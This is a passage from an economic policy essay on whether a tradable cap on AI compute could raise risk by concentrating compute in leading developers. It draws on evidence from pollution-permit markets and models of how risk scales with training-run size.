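The two plants in the carbon example must each cut 100 tonnes, at $20 a tonne for A and $80 for B. Suppose they emit sulphur dioxide instead, and a tonne does $30 of harm at A and $150 at B. If they trade one for one, A makes all the cuts and the total cost falls from $10,000 to $4,000, as before. But B now emits 100 tonnes more than it would have without the trade, which adds $15,000 of harm, while A emits 100 tonnes less, which removes $3,000. Both firms gain from the $6,000 saving, but total harm rises by $12,000, and the people who live near B lose more than the firms gain.

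With a ratio of 5 to 1, B needs five of A's allowances to cover one tonne. A would have to cut five tonnes to free them, which would cost $100. B can cut its own tonne for $80, so the harmful trade stops.

A different trade is now worthwhile. One of B's allowances covers five tonnes at A, so by spending $80 to cut an extra tonne, B can save A $100. If B cuts 20 tonnes more than its original 100, A need not cut at all, and the total cost is $9,600. Harm is the same as if each plant had made its own cuts, although the two plants together emit 80 tonnes more. Unlike an ordinary cap, which fixes total tonnage and lets harm vary, the ratio fixes total harm.

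Environmental economists Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn calculated such ratios for the whole United States and summarised the results in a 2010 article for *Regulation*, the magazine of the Cato Institute, a think tank. Their model starts with all the country's reported emissions in 2002, adds one ton of one pollutant at one source, and calculates the increase in national damage, which comes mostly from early deaths. They repeated this for six pollutants at about 10,000 sources. A ton of sulphur dioxide emitted in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City, does as much damage as 50 tons emitted in Klamath County, Oregon. A ton of fine particles does about 170 times as much damage in the most harmful place as in the least harmful.

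These ratios are only as accurate as the estimates of harm used to set them, and Tietenberg points out that the right ratio changes as factories open and close. In practice, American programmes for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides let firms trade ton for ton.

### The sulphur dioxide market

The best-known case is the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to halve sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. It began with the 263 dirtiest generating units in 1995 and expanded in 2000 to every unit above 25 megawatts. Units received free allowances based on how much fuel they had burned in 1985–87, and their owners could trade these one for one anywhere in the country.

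Ignoring location seemed reasonable at the time. According to Tietenberg, modelling before the programme began had predicted that unrestricted trading would produce cuts in the same areas that a more complicated scheme would have targeted. Congress was also mainly worried about damage to lakes, soils and forests. Later research showed how much sulphur dioxide harms human health by turning into fine particles that people breathe in.

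Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, estimated how trading affected health in 2002. They compared each unit's actual emissions with a no-trade case, in which each unit's emissions matched its own allowances for the year plus any saved allowances it used. Emissions total 10.2 million tons in both cases, so any difference in harm comes from location.

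Trading raised the damage by $2.1 billion in 1995 dollars, or 1.8%, and caused an estimated 386 extra deaths. (An earlier version of the paper, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2015), reports the same 1.8% as $2.4 billion in 2000 dollars.) Trading increased the damage in every version of the calculation, but the amount depends on the value placed on a life and the assumed deadliness of fine particles. The increase falls to $750 million if a life is valued at $2 million instead of $6 million, and rises to $3.4 billion, with 638 deaths, if particles are assumed to be deadlier.

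Much of America's low-sulphur coal comes from Wyoming and Utah, so western power stations could cut emissions cheaply by burning it. Eastern ones had to pay to bring it across the country, and many preferred to buy allowances from the west. Because the east is also more densely populated, emissions were generally most expensive to cut where they did most harm, and trade moved them towards people. In central and eastern Pennsylvania, northern Virginia and most of Maryland, damage rose by 5 to 10%.

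Chan and colleagues' second comparison, unlike the first, favored the market. They compared it with a uniform standard that would have held 761 older coal-fired units to the same emission rate, set to keep the units' total emissions unchanged. Compared with this standard, the market saved about $200 million, or a fifth of the units' compliance costs. It also reduced health damage by $170 million and prevented about 25 deaths.

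Trade can appear to have raised or lowered damage, depending on the comparison. The 761 units emitted about 7 million tons in 2002, but their own allowances for the year covered only 5 million. They covered two-thirds of the difference with allowances from other units, many of them in the west. The uniform standard lets the 761 units emit the same 7 million tons, so comparing trade with it leaves out the effect of that transfer and measures only the effect of how they divided the tons among themselves. Most of these units are near large populations, so moving tons among them changed the damage little. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their uniform standard "in fact incorporates trading". They also warn against subtracting the $2.1 billion of damage from the $200 million of savings, because the damage estimate covers every unit in the programme and the savings estimate covers only the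 761.

*The social cost of trading* (Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn, 2011) found that trade increased damage in both comparisons for the years 2000 to 2007. The increases were similar to or greater than the $0.7 billion to $2.1 billion a year that others estimated trade had saved.

| Study | Trading compared with | Change in yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | No trade | +$2.1 billion |
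| Chan and colleagues | Uniform standard for 761 units | −$0.17 billion |
| Henry and colleagues, lower value of life | First allocation | +$0.8 to 1.1 billion |
| Henry and colleagues, lower value of life | Uniform standard | +$1.5 to 1.9 billion |
| Henry and colleagues, EPA value of life | First allocation | +$2.4 to 3.2 billion |
| Henry and colleagues, EPA value of life | Uniform standard | +$4.4 to 5.4 billion |

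The two studies roughly agree about what happens when allowances move away from the units that first received them. Chan and colleagues' main estimate, $2.1 billion, uses a value of life close to the EPA's and is a little below the corresponding range from Henry and colleagues. Their estimate with a low value of life, $750 million, is also just below the corresponding range. Muller worked on both studies, so their agreement is not fully independent. The studies disagree about the uniform standard, where the answer depends heavily on which units the standard covers and how many tons it gives them.

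Someone deciding between a market and a conventional rule needs to compare the market with a standard, and to know exactly what that standard would have been. The no-trade comparison is narrower. It shows how harm changes when allowances change hands and the total stays the same, which is also the question about trade in compute. For sulphur dioxide, trading increased harm by less than 2%, far less than in the two-plant example.

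### Markets where trade did not increase the harm

Trade moved sulphur towards people because the plants whose emissions did more harm also tended to face higher costs of cutting them. This was not the case in another American market, the NOx Budget Program, which capped summer emissions of nitrogen oxides from 1,769 generating units in the Midwest and East between 2003 and 2008. *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market* (Deschenes and Weber, 2025) estimated how much each unit cut because of the market by comparing its actual emissions with what it would have emitted without the programme. The estimate of emissions without the programme used the unit's emissions in uncapped months and those of units outside the region. The paper then compared the market with a rule that would achieve the same total reduction by requiring every coal unit to cut by the same percentage.

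The market cost $413 million per summer and prevented 303 deaths, while the uniform rule would have cost about $2.5 billion and prevented 305. Which units made the cuts hardly mattered for health, because units that made large cuts were only slightly less harmful per ton than units that made small ones. Unlike the standard for the 761 sulphur units, this rule would have covered all the coal units in the market, so the comparison leaves out no transfers from other coal units.

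The estimate of deaths is probably more reliable than the sixfold cost saving, which assumes that each unit's marginal cost rises linearly. But the estimate of deaths covers only those from fine particles, whereas the programme mainly targeted ozone, which may spread differently.

Trade might also send pollution into poor or minority neighbourhoods, which has been a concern with two Californian markets. The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, replaced more than 40 conventional rules in the Los Angeles area in 1994 and initially covered 392 facilities. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, matched these facilities with similar ones in other parts of California that had poor air but kept conventional rules. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell about 20% more at the RECLAIM facilities, and the change did not vary significantly with the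 neighbourhood's income or ethnic make-up.

This finding concerns emissions near each facility, but wind carries pollution elsewhere. Deschenes and Weber describe a later study of RECLAIM by Grainger and Ruangmas, which modelled where the pollution went. It found that air quality improved more in richer areas, and that Black residents gained relative to white residents while Hispanic residents lost. So RECLAIM reduced pollution, but the evidence that it did so evenly is weaker than the facility-level finding suggests.

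California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, caps a gas that mixes evenly through the atmosphere, but the same plants also release soot and nitrogen oxides. In *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng tested whether carbon trading had shifted these local pollutants towards disadvantaged communities. The market covers only facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so they used smaller facilities as a comparison group. In their 2020 draft, they put the estimated changes in emissions into a model of how wind disperses pollution. At the industrial facilities in their sample, the market lowered emissions of greenhouse gases, soot and nitrogen oxides by 3 to 9% a year between 2012 and 2017. The gap between disadvantaged and other communities in exposure to pollution from these facilities narrowed by 6 to 10% a year.

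The California studies mostly measure who breathes the pollution rather than the total harm it does, so they do not contradict the sulphur results. Together with the NOx Budget Program, these findings suggest that one-for-one trade in a local pollutant is not harmful in itself but becomes harmful when the firms most willing to buy permits are also those whose emissions do the most damage.

### Unequal harm without geography

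The same condition applies to compute. An aggregate cap counts every FLOP the same, but some uses of compute may be much more dangerous than others. If the more dangerous users are also willing to pay the most, a one-for-one sale can increase the danger even though total compute stays fixed. If willingness to pay has little to do with danger, trade may do no more harm than it did in the NOx Budget Program.

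This geographic problem does not apply to AI compute. A power station's transfer coefficients depend on its location and the wind, and a regulator can check them by measuring the air. Moving a data centre from Virginia to Wyoming would barely change what a model trained there can do or who might suffer from its misuse, since people can copy a model or use it over the internet. Dividing a country into trading zones would therefore achieve little. There is also no tested method for converting FLOP into harm, whereas dispersion models can convert tonnes of pollution into concentrations.

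Trading ratios for pollution also rely on a simplification that may not hold for compute. Each coefficient in the equation for qⱼ is a constant, so the thousandth tonne from a chimney adds as much to the town's air as the first. The danger of a FLOP may depend on which job it belongs to and how large that job already is. A developer can use the same chips, in the same place, to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. A ratio fixed for each developer, like the 5 to 1 for plant B, would treat both jobs alike.

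## Does AI risk follow the largest training run or the total amount of compute?

If the danger of a FLOP depends on the size of the job it belongs to, a regulator cannot judge a sale of allowances without some idea of how fast danger grows with job size. Nobody can yet measure that rate, so the best available approach is to consider a few simple possibilities, work out what each implies about trade, and check which fits the evidence.

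### Three risk functions

Let x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ be the sizes of the training runs that developers carry out in a year. Risk might depend on their sum, as it does for carbon dioxide:

R = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

It might instead depend only on the largest run, in which case the smaller ones add nothing:

R = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Or every run might add something, but not in proportion to its size. A simple way to write this is to raise each size to a power α before adding:

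R = x₁^α + x₂^α + … + xₙ^α

If a training run's danger is proportional to its size raised to the power α, doubling its size makes it four times as dangerous when α is 2 and about 1.4 times as dangerous when α is ½.

The power formula also allows for cases between the other two. With α = 1, it is the sum. With α = 10, a run of 60 units counts about 60 million times as much as a run of 10, so in practice only the largest run matters. With α = 0, every run counts the same, so the formula gives the number of runs.

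These functions are illustrations that nobody has fitted to records of harm. Risk has no natural unit, so a score of 60 on one function can't be compared with a score of 100 on another. Each function is useful only for working out whether a trade would raise or lower risk if that function were right.

### A sale among five developers

Suppose the cap is 100 units and five developers hold 20 each. One of them buys 10 units from each of the others, so it now has 60 and the others have 10 each. Every developer uses all its units for one training run.

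| Risk function | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 100 | None |
| Largest run | 20 | 60 | Triples |
| Sum of squares (α = 2) | 2,000 | 4,000 | Doubles |
| Sum of square roots (α = ½) | 22.4 | 20.4 | Falls by 9% |

The same sale is harmless, dangerous or mildly beneficial, depending on the function. Under the power formula, moving compute from small runs to a large one raises the total danger if α is above 1, because danger then grows faster than size, and lowers it if α is below 1.

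With squares, each unit traded also adds more harm as one developer keeps buying. When all five developers hold 20 units, the first unit sold adds 41 to the buyer's score and takes 39 from the seller's, a net increase of 2. Once the buyer has 60 and a seller has 10, one more unit adds 121 and takes away 19, a net increase of 102. Regulators could set a fixed trading ratio for two power stations, but a ratio for two developers would be out of date after every sale.

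The example assumes that the buyer puts all its allowances into one run. If it split them into six runs of 10 units instead, the largest run in the market would be half the size it was before the sale. Whether a buyer would do that depends on why it wants the extra compute.

### Why a new danger may appear first in the largest run

As developers add compute, data and parameters together, a model's average error falls smoothly, along curves that researchers call scaling laws. Its abilities improve less smoothly, and researchers call those that appear suddenly emergent capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its first versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

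Some researchers doubt that the jumps are real. They argue that all-or-nothing scoring makes steady progress look sudden, because an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit gets no marks. According to the article, though, all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. This seems right for many risks, because a cyberattack that almost gets in does no damage.

This kind of danger depends on a threshold. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a weapon only if its training run uses at least 50 units of compute. Before the sale, none of the five developers could build such a model, and afterwards one can. Models are easy to copy, so one may be enough to cause harm. If the threshold were 15 units, all five developers could have built the dangerous model before the sale, and only the buyer could afterwards. Concentration is therefore most worrying when a dangerous model would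 take slightly more compute than anyone has yet used in a training run.

The first model with a dangerous ability is the hardest to prepare for. Its developer may not test for an ability that no earlier model had, and may release the model without knowing it has the ability. By the time smaller developers can match that model, defenders have had a chance to study the problem. The largest training run is therefore especially important, even if later models cause most of the damage.

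Scale may also help because some training methods do little for small runs but a lot for large ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with made-up numbers, one method makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If the benefit grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, tripling a run raises it by only about 13%. The effect therefore supports the view that risk follows the largest run, but a sale that only triples the buyer's run would add little through this effect.

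### The thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used this reasoning to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Training compute has practical advantages, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A developer can estimate it before the run starts, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. A numerical threshold is also harder to dispute than a phrase such as "advanced system". And because the largest runs cost many millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

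The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This count includes the main run, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, also used 10²⁶, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

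A sale can make the buyer subject to more of these rules. Suppose a unit in the example is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each developer starts with enough for a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. After the sale, the buyer has enough for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would also exceed the Californian threshold. The buyer may still carry out that run, because the thresholds trigger duties rather than prohibit training.

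The laws only partly support the second risk function. They apply to every model above the threshold, so five large runs bring five sets of duties, whereas a function based only on the largest run would leave out the other four runs. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter to decide where to look more closely. A filter can be useful even if compute is only loosely related to harm, but a market that prices danger by FLOP would need a much closer relationship.

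### Experiments use more compute than the final run

Most of a leading developer's compute goes to work other than the final training run. An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, the run would cost about $210 million. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). By this rough estimate, one such run would make up 2 to 3% of the bill. Most of the bill paid for research and development, and less than a third paid for serving customers.

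Much of a developer's research consists of trying ideas on smaller models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. If a company doubles its research compute and keeps the same staff, progress speeds up by 37%. The formula does not mention the size of any single run.

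If AI systems do the research labour, L also requires compute. A company that doubles both L and C doubles its rate of progress, so progress becomes proportional to compute. This is the best argument for limiting total compute. It also explains why several proposals would restrict all the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, including experiments, data generation and internal inference. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would even count doubtful activities as capabilities work, since leaving out something important does more damage than including too much.

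Estimates differ on how much compute has contributed so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas, and the extra compute causes some of the acceleration. He says this result does not depend on the exact formula and supports rules that restrict research compute.

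The argument from experiments supports a limit on each company's research compute at least as well as a limit on their combined total. Suppose the five developers use their allowances for research instead of for single large runs, and keep the same staff. After the sale, the buyer's research is 64% faster and each seller's is 27% slower, so the sum of their research speeds falls by about 9%. The whole field slows down slightly if developers publish what they learn, but if they keep it secret, the buyer pulls ahead faster than anyone could have before the sale.

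### Copies at work and chances of an accident

Inference compute determines how many copies of a finished model can work at once. A model with half a trillion parameters needs about 10¹² FLOP per token on Bornstein and Bedi's figures. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, 10²⁶ FLOP would keep around 60,000 copies running continuously for a year. More copies can attack more computer networks or write more individually tailored propaganda. Compute is most like carbon dioxide when all developers run equally capable models, because a sale of inference allowances then moves copies from one data centre to another without changing the total number.

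Inference compute can also improve a model's answers. A user can give the same prompt a hundred times and keep the best result, or have the model reason for longer before it answers. A developer can therefore replace some training compute with inference compute, which makes it harder to separate the effect of a large training run from that of a large total amount of compute.

Risk also depends on the number of developers, since each one might make a serious mistake. If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single developer. A cap of 100 units on total compute permits one developer or a hundred, with very different chances of an accident. This risk is therefore a weak reason to limit total compute, though people sometimes give it as one.

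Low values of α describe accidents better. If every developer is equally likely to have an accident, α is 0 and the sale doesn't change the risk, because five developers remain. If accident risk rises with the size of a run, but less than proportionally, the square-root function is about right and the sale makes accidents less likely.

Rarer accidents can still do more harm in total. Suppose the chance of an accident rises with the square root of a run's size, and the damage from an accident rises in proportion to size. Expected damage from each run then rises with size to the power 1.5. In the example, total expected damage rises 32%, from 447 to 591. Whether fewer developers would be safer therefore depends partly on how bad an accident at the largest one would be.

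### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

All three functions depend on a run's size in FLOP, but recent evidence suggests that size is a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years and that public estimates of Claude's training compute were usually too high. Bornstein and Bedi's figure for a state-of-the-art model, close to 10²⁷ FLOP, is more than ten times what most of those Claude models used.

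Most of the 2026 Claude models would thus fall below California's threshold. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, drew the same conclusion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, and that since June the company had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expected the lower threshold to cover more models from Anthropic than from most rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. A company would have little reason to invent evidence for a rule that burdens it most, though it does benefit from a reputation for efficiency.

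Anthropic's very largest models may be exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that they may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that Fable 5.0 could have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods would cut this by a factor of three. Nobody outside the company can check those numbers. If he is right, the strongest models still come from the largest runs, and there is still a case for the second risk function, though a weaker one.

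BackslashN also reports that Anthropic clarified the figure includes compute used after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This matters because a company could otherwise stay under 10²⁶ by not counting the later stages.

Anthropic's total compute grew very quickly while its training runs stayed fairly small. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. We would expect this pattern if experiments produced the better algorithms, and Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the pattern does not prove that experiments produced them, since revenue, staff and the help that researchers get from AI grew over the same years.

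### How quickly a smaller run catches up

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it rises about sixfold a year. According to the research group Epoch AI, the method places models on a common scale of capability, combines their scores with data on the compute each one took, and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites older, slower estimates, in which efficiency doubles every nine months, or rises about 2.5-fold a year.

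At a sixfold rate, a developer with 10 units could match today's 60-unit run after one year. At the slower rate, it would need almost two. The sale would therefore give the buyer a temporary lead, because the sellers could later match its current run if the better methods reach them. But if the buyer still has 60 units after a year of sixfold progress, its next run would be equivalent to a 360-unit run today.

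The risk functions can take this into account if each run's size is multiplied by its developer's efficiency. Writing A for efficiency, the second function becomes

R = max(A₁x₁, A₂x₂, …, Aₙxₙ)

and the other two change in the same way. A developer whose methods are three times as good as everyone else's can match the buyer's 60-unit run with its original 20 units and no trade at all. The regulator could count x from the records of chips in use, but A is a trade secret and differs between kinds of task.

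### What OpenAI's loss record can and cannot settle

The most detailed public evidence on progress in pretraining comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over every word in a test text. A lower loss means better prediction.

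OpenAI tested 13 models on text from its own codebase. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability that a typical model gave to the right next word rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The ratio is uncertain because there were so few models, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

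Better algorithms are a natural explanation, since standard scaling laws predicted a slowdown. But Raschka notes that OpenAI did not plot loss against training compute, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and a series of larger runs at about the same time. If so, the kink in the curve reflects OpenAI catching up, partly through larger runs.

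The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so most of the improvement must have come from somewhere other than pretraining. The loss curve may be somewhat distorted, because the test text was small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's whole shape is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

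### Capability gained after pretraining, or from other models

The main stage after pretraining is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards successful answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The index is Anthropic's own, and not every model was tested under the same conditions, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain that way.

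Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed them to reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think it plausible that later training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

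Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so these comparisons count against measuring only the pretraining run, as most published estimates of training compute do. They count less against the European rule, which includes compute from later stages. Improvements that take little compute are harder to account for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many methods applied after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase, while using far less compute. In the example, a fivefold improvement would make a 20-unit model equivalent to a 100-unit one, putting it ahead of the buyer's.

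A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training run. If the four sellers in the example could train on answers from the buyer's 60-unit model, their 10-unit runs would produce better models than runs of that size normally do. Distillation makes the largest run more important in one respect, because that run raises what other developers can do. It also makes a small developer's compute a less reliable measure of how dangerous its model is.

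Some dangerous models need little compute. When researchers set MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, to look for toxic substances instead of safe ones, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. None of the three functions would pick out such a model, because almost all its danger comes from the subject it specialises in.

### Which harms fit which function

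Whether risk follows the largest training run or total compute depends on the kind of harm. The table applies the five-developer sale to each kind. It assumes that the developers have equally efficient algorithms and use their allowances for the activity in each row.

| Harm | Best simple measure | Effect of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability that no model has had before | Largest run | Rises, if the step lies between 20 and 60 units |
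| Large-scale misuse of an ability that many models share | Total inference compute | Little or none |
| Research that outpaces safety work | Research compute, by company if findings stay secret | The buyer speeds up and the sellers slow down |
| Frequent accidents of similar severity | Number of developers, or α below 1 | None, or a small fall |
| Accidents whose severity grows with the model | α above 1, if severity grows fast enough | Rises |
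| Misuse of specialised models, such as those for chemistry | Subject matter, not compute | Unpredictable |

The first two rows can describe the same threat at different times. For example, a large training run might produce the first model that can find and exploit weaknesses in a power grid's software. Until then, the size of the largest run determines whether the attack is possible. Once several developers have such models, the number of copies running determines how many grids attackers can probe. A market that caps only total compute would suit the later stage much better than the earlier one.

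Compute is most like carbon dioxide when developers use it to run ordinary models for ordinary customers, and least like it when a developer builds a model more capable than any existing one. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI weakens the link between FLOP and capability, but it does not show that the largest run is harmless. At equal efficiency, 60 units still produce a better model than 20, and on the estimates above smaller developers take a year or two to catch up. When the danger is one that nobody has yet seen, that lead is probably reason enough for a regulator to care who buys the allowances and how much compute goes into a single run.

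## Would trading move compute toward the leading developers?

In the example of five developers, one wanted to buy 40 units and the other four agreed to sell. Whether real developers would do the same depends on how much an extra unit of compute is worth to each. In a market, allowances go to whoever gains most from one more unit, because that buyer can outbid the rest.

### Why a leader buys and the others sell

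Suppose a developer with x units of compute earns

V = k√x

where k measures how much money it makes from a given result. The square root builds in diminishing returns, since four times the compute only doubles the earnings. One more unit is worth about k/(2√x), the derivative of V. A developer buys allowances while this is above the market price p and sells while it is below, so it stops trading when

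k/(2√x) = p, which means x = (k/2p)².

All developers face the same price, so their holdings settle in proportion to k². A developer whose k is three times another's ends up with nine times the compute.

Now suppose four of the five developers have a k of 1 and the leader has a k of √6, or about 2.45, so the leader earns 2.45 times as much as any of the others from the same compute. When all five hold 20 units, one more unit is worth 0.27 to the leader and 0.11 to each of the others. The leader therefore buys units from the others until it has 60 and they have 10 each, because one more unit is then worth 0.158 to all of them. This is the sale whose effect on risk varied so much with the risk function.

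Everyone profits from the trade. The leader pays 6.3 for its 40 units and earns 8.0 more, while each seller earns 1.3 less but receives 1.6 for the units it sells. The combined earnings of the five developers rise by about 10%.

The result does not depend on the square root. If earnings are kx^β, with β between 0 and 1, holdings settle in proportion to k^(1/(1−β)). When β is higher, returns diminish more slowly, so a smaller advantage produces the same concentration.

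| β | Extra earnings from doubling compute | Advantage in k that gives the leader six times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 4.2 times |
| 0.45 | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 41% | 2.45 times |
| 0.8 | 74% | 1.4 times |

The 0.45 row uses the exponent on research compute in Greenblatt's formula, so it applies if earnings are proportional to the speed of research. When β reaches 1, returns no longer diminish, and the developer with the highest k outbids everyone else for every unit.

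### What strengthens the pull

A large customer base raises k directly. An improvement worth $1 a year to each user is worth $1 billion a year to a company with a billion users. OpenAI has roughly that many, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A rival with 400 million similar users would have a k about two and a half times smaller, which is a large enough gap for the example to work.

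Better algorithms have a similar effect if earnings follow the square root. A developer with efficiency A earns k√(Ax), and holdings settle in proportion to k²A. A developer three times as efficient as a rival with the same k would therefore buy three times as much compute. But in Bornstein and Bedi's model, where the benefit of compute is a smaller error, efficiency has the opposite effect. Error cannot fall below zero, so an efficient company soon has little left to gain. With an exponent of 1 in their formula, a company that tripled its efficiency would want 42% less compute at the same price. The recent record fits the first model better, since Anthropic's compute bill kept growing while its methods improved, although its revenue was also rising fast.

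A winner-take-all reward can make the last few units of compute extremely valuable, but it does not always lead to trade. Suppose two rivals with equal models earn $5 billion each, and buying one unit from the other would let a developer take the whole $10 billion. The buyer would gain $5 billion and the seller would lose $5 billion, so they have no reason to trade. If competition between them lowers what they charge customers, and each earns only $3 billion, the buyer would gain $7 billion and the seller would lose $3 billion, so any price between those amounts would benefit both. Developers with no chance of winning lose nothing in the contest by selling, so the leaders would probably buy from them first.

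Cheap capital also helps a developer buy compute, because the developer pays for compute now and earns from it later. Suppose one developer can raise money at 5% a year and an equally able rival pays 15%. The square-root rule implies that the first buys 20% more compute than the rival if the earnings arrive after one year, and 73% more if they take three. Capital costs in the industry differ widely. The analyst Nick Patience noted in November 2026 that Anthropic had just raised about $81.3 billion by listing its shares, while unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, yielded around 15%. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that debt markets are almost closed to companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centres, according to 杨's Chinese report *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with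 those companies, but CoreWeave's bond yield is consistent with his claim. That evidence concerns firms that rent out chips, though, and small AI developers may find it easier or harder to borrow.

AI that speeds up a developer's own research could matter most in the long run. In Greenblatt's formula, research compute is worth more to a company with more research labour, human or AI. If earnings are proportional to research speed, holdings settle in proportion to labour, so a company whose AI systems double its effective research staff would buy twice as much compute. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) had described the gains from such use as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that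 to change within a few years. If AI eventually does all the research labour, β rises to 1, and a slight advantage would be enough for one company to win every allowance.

### What weakens it

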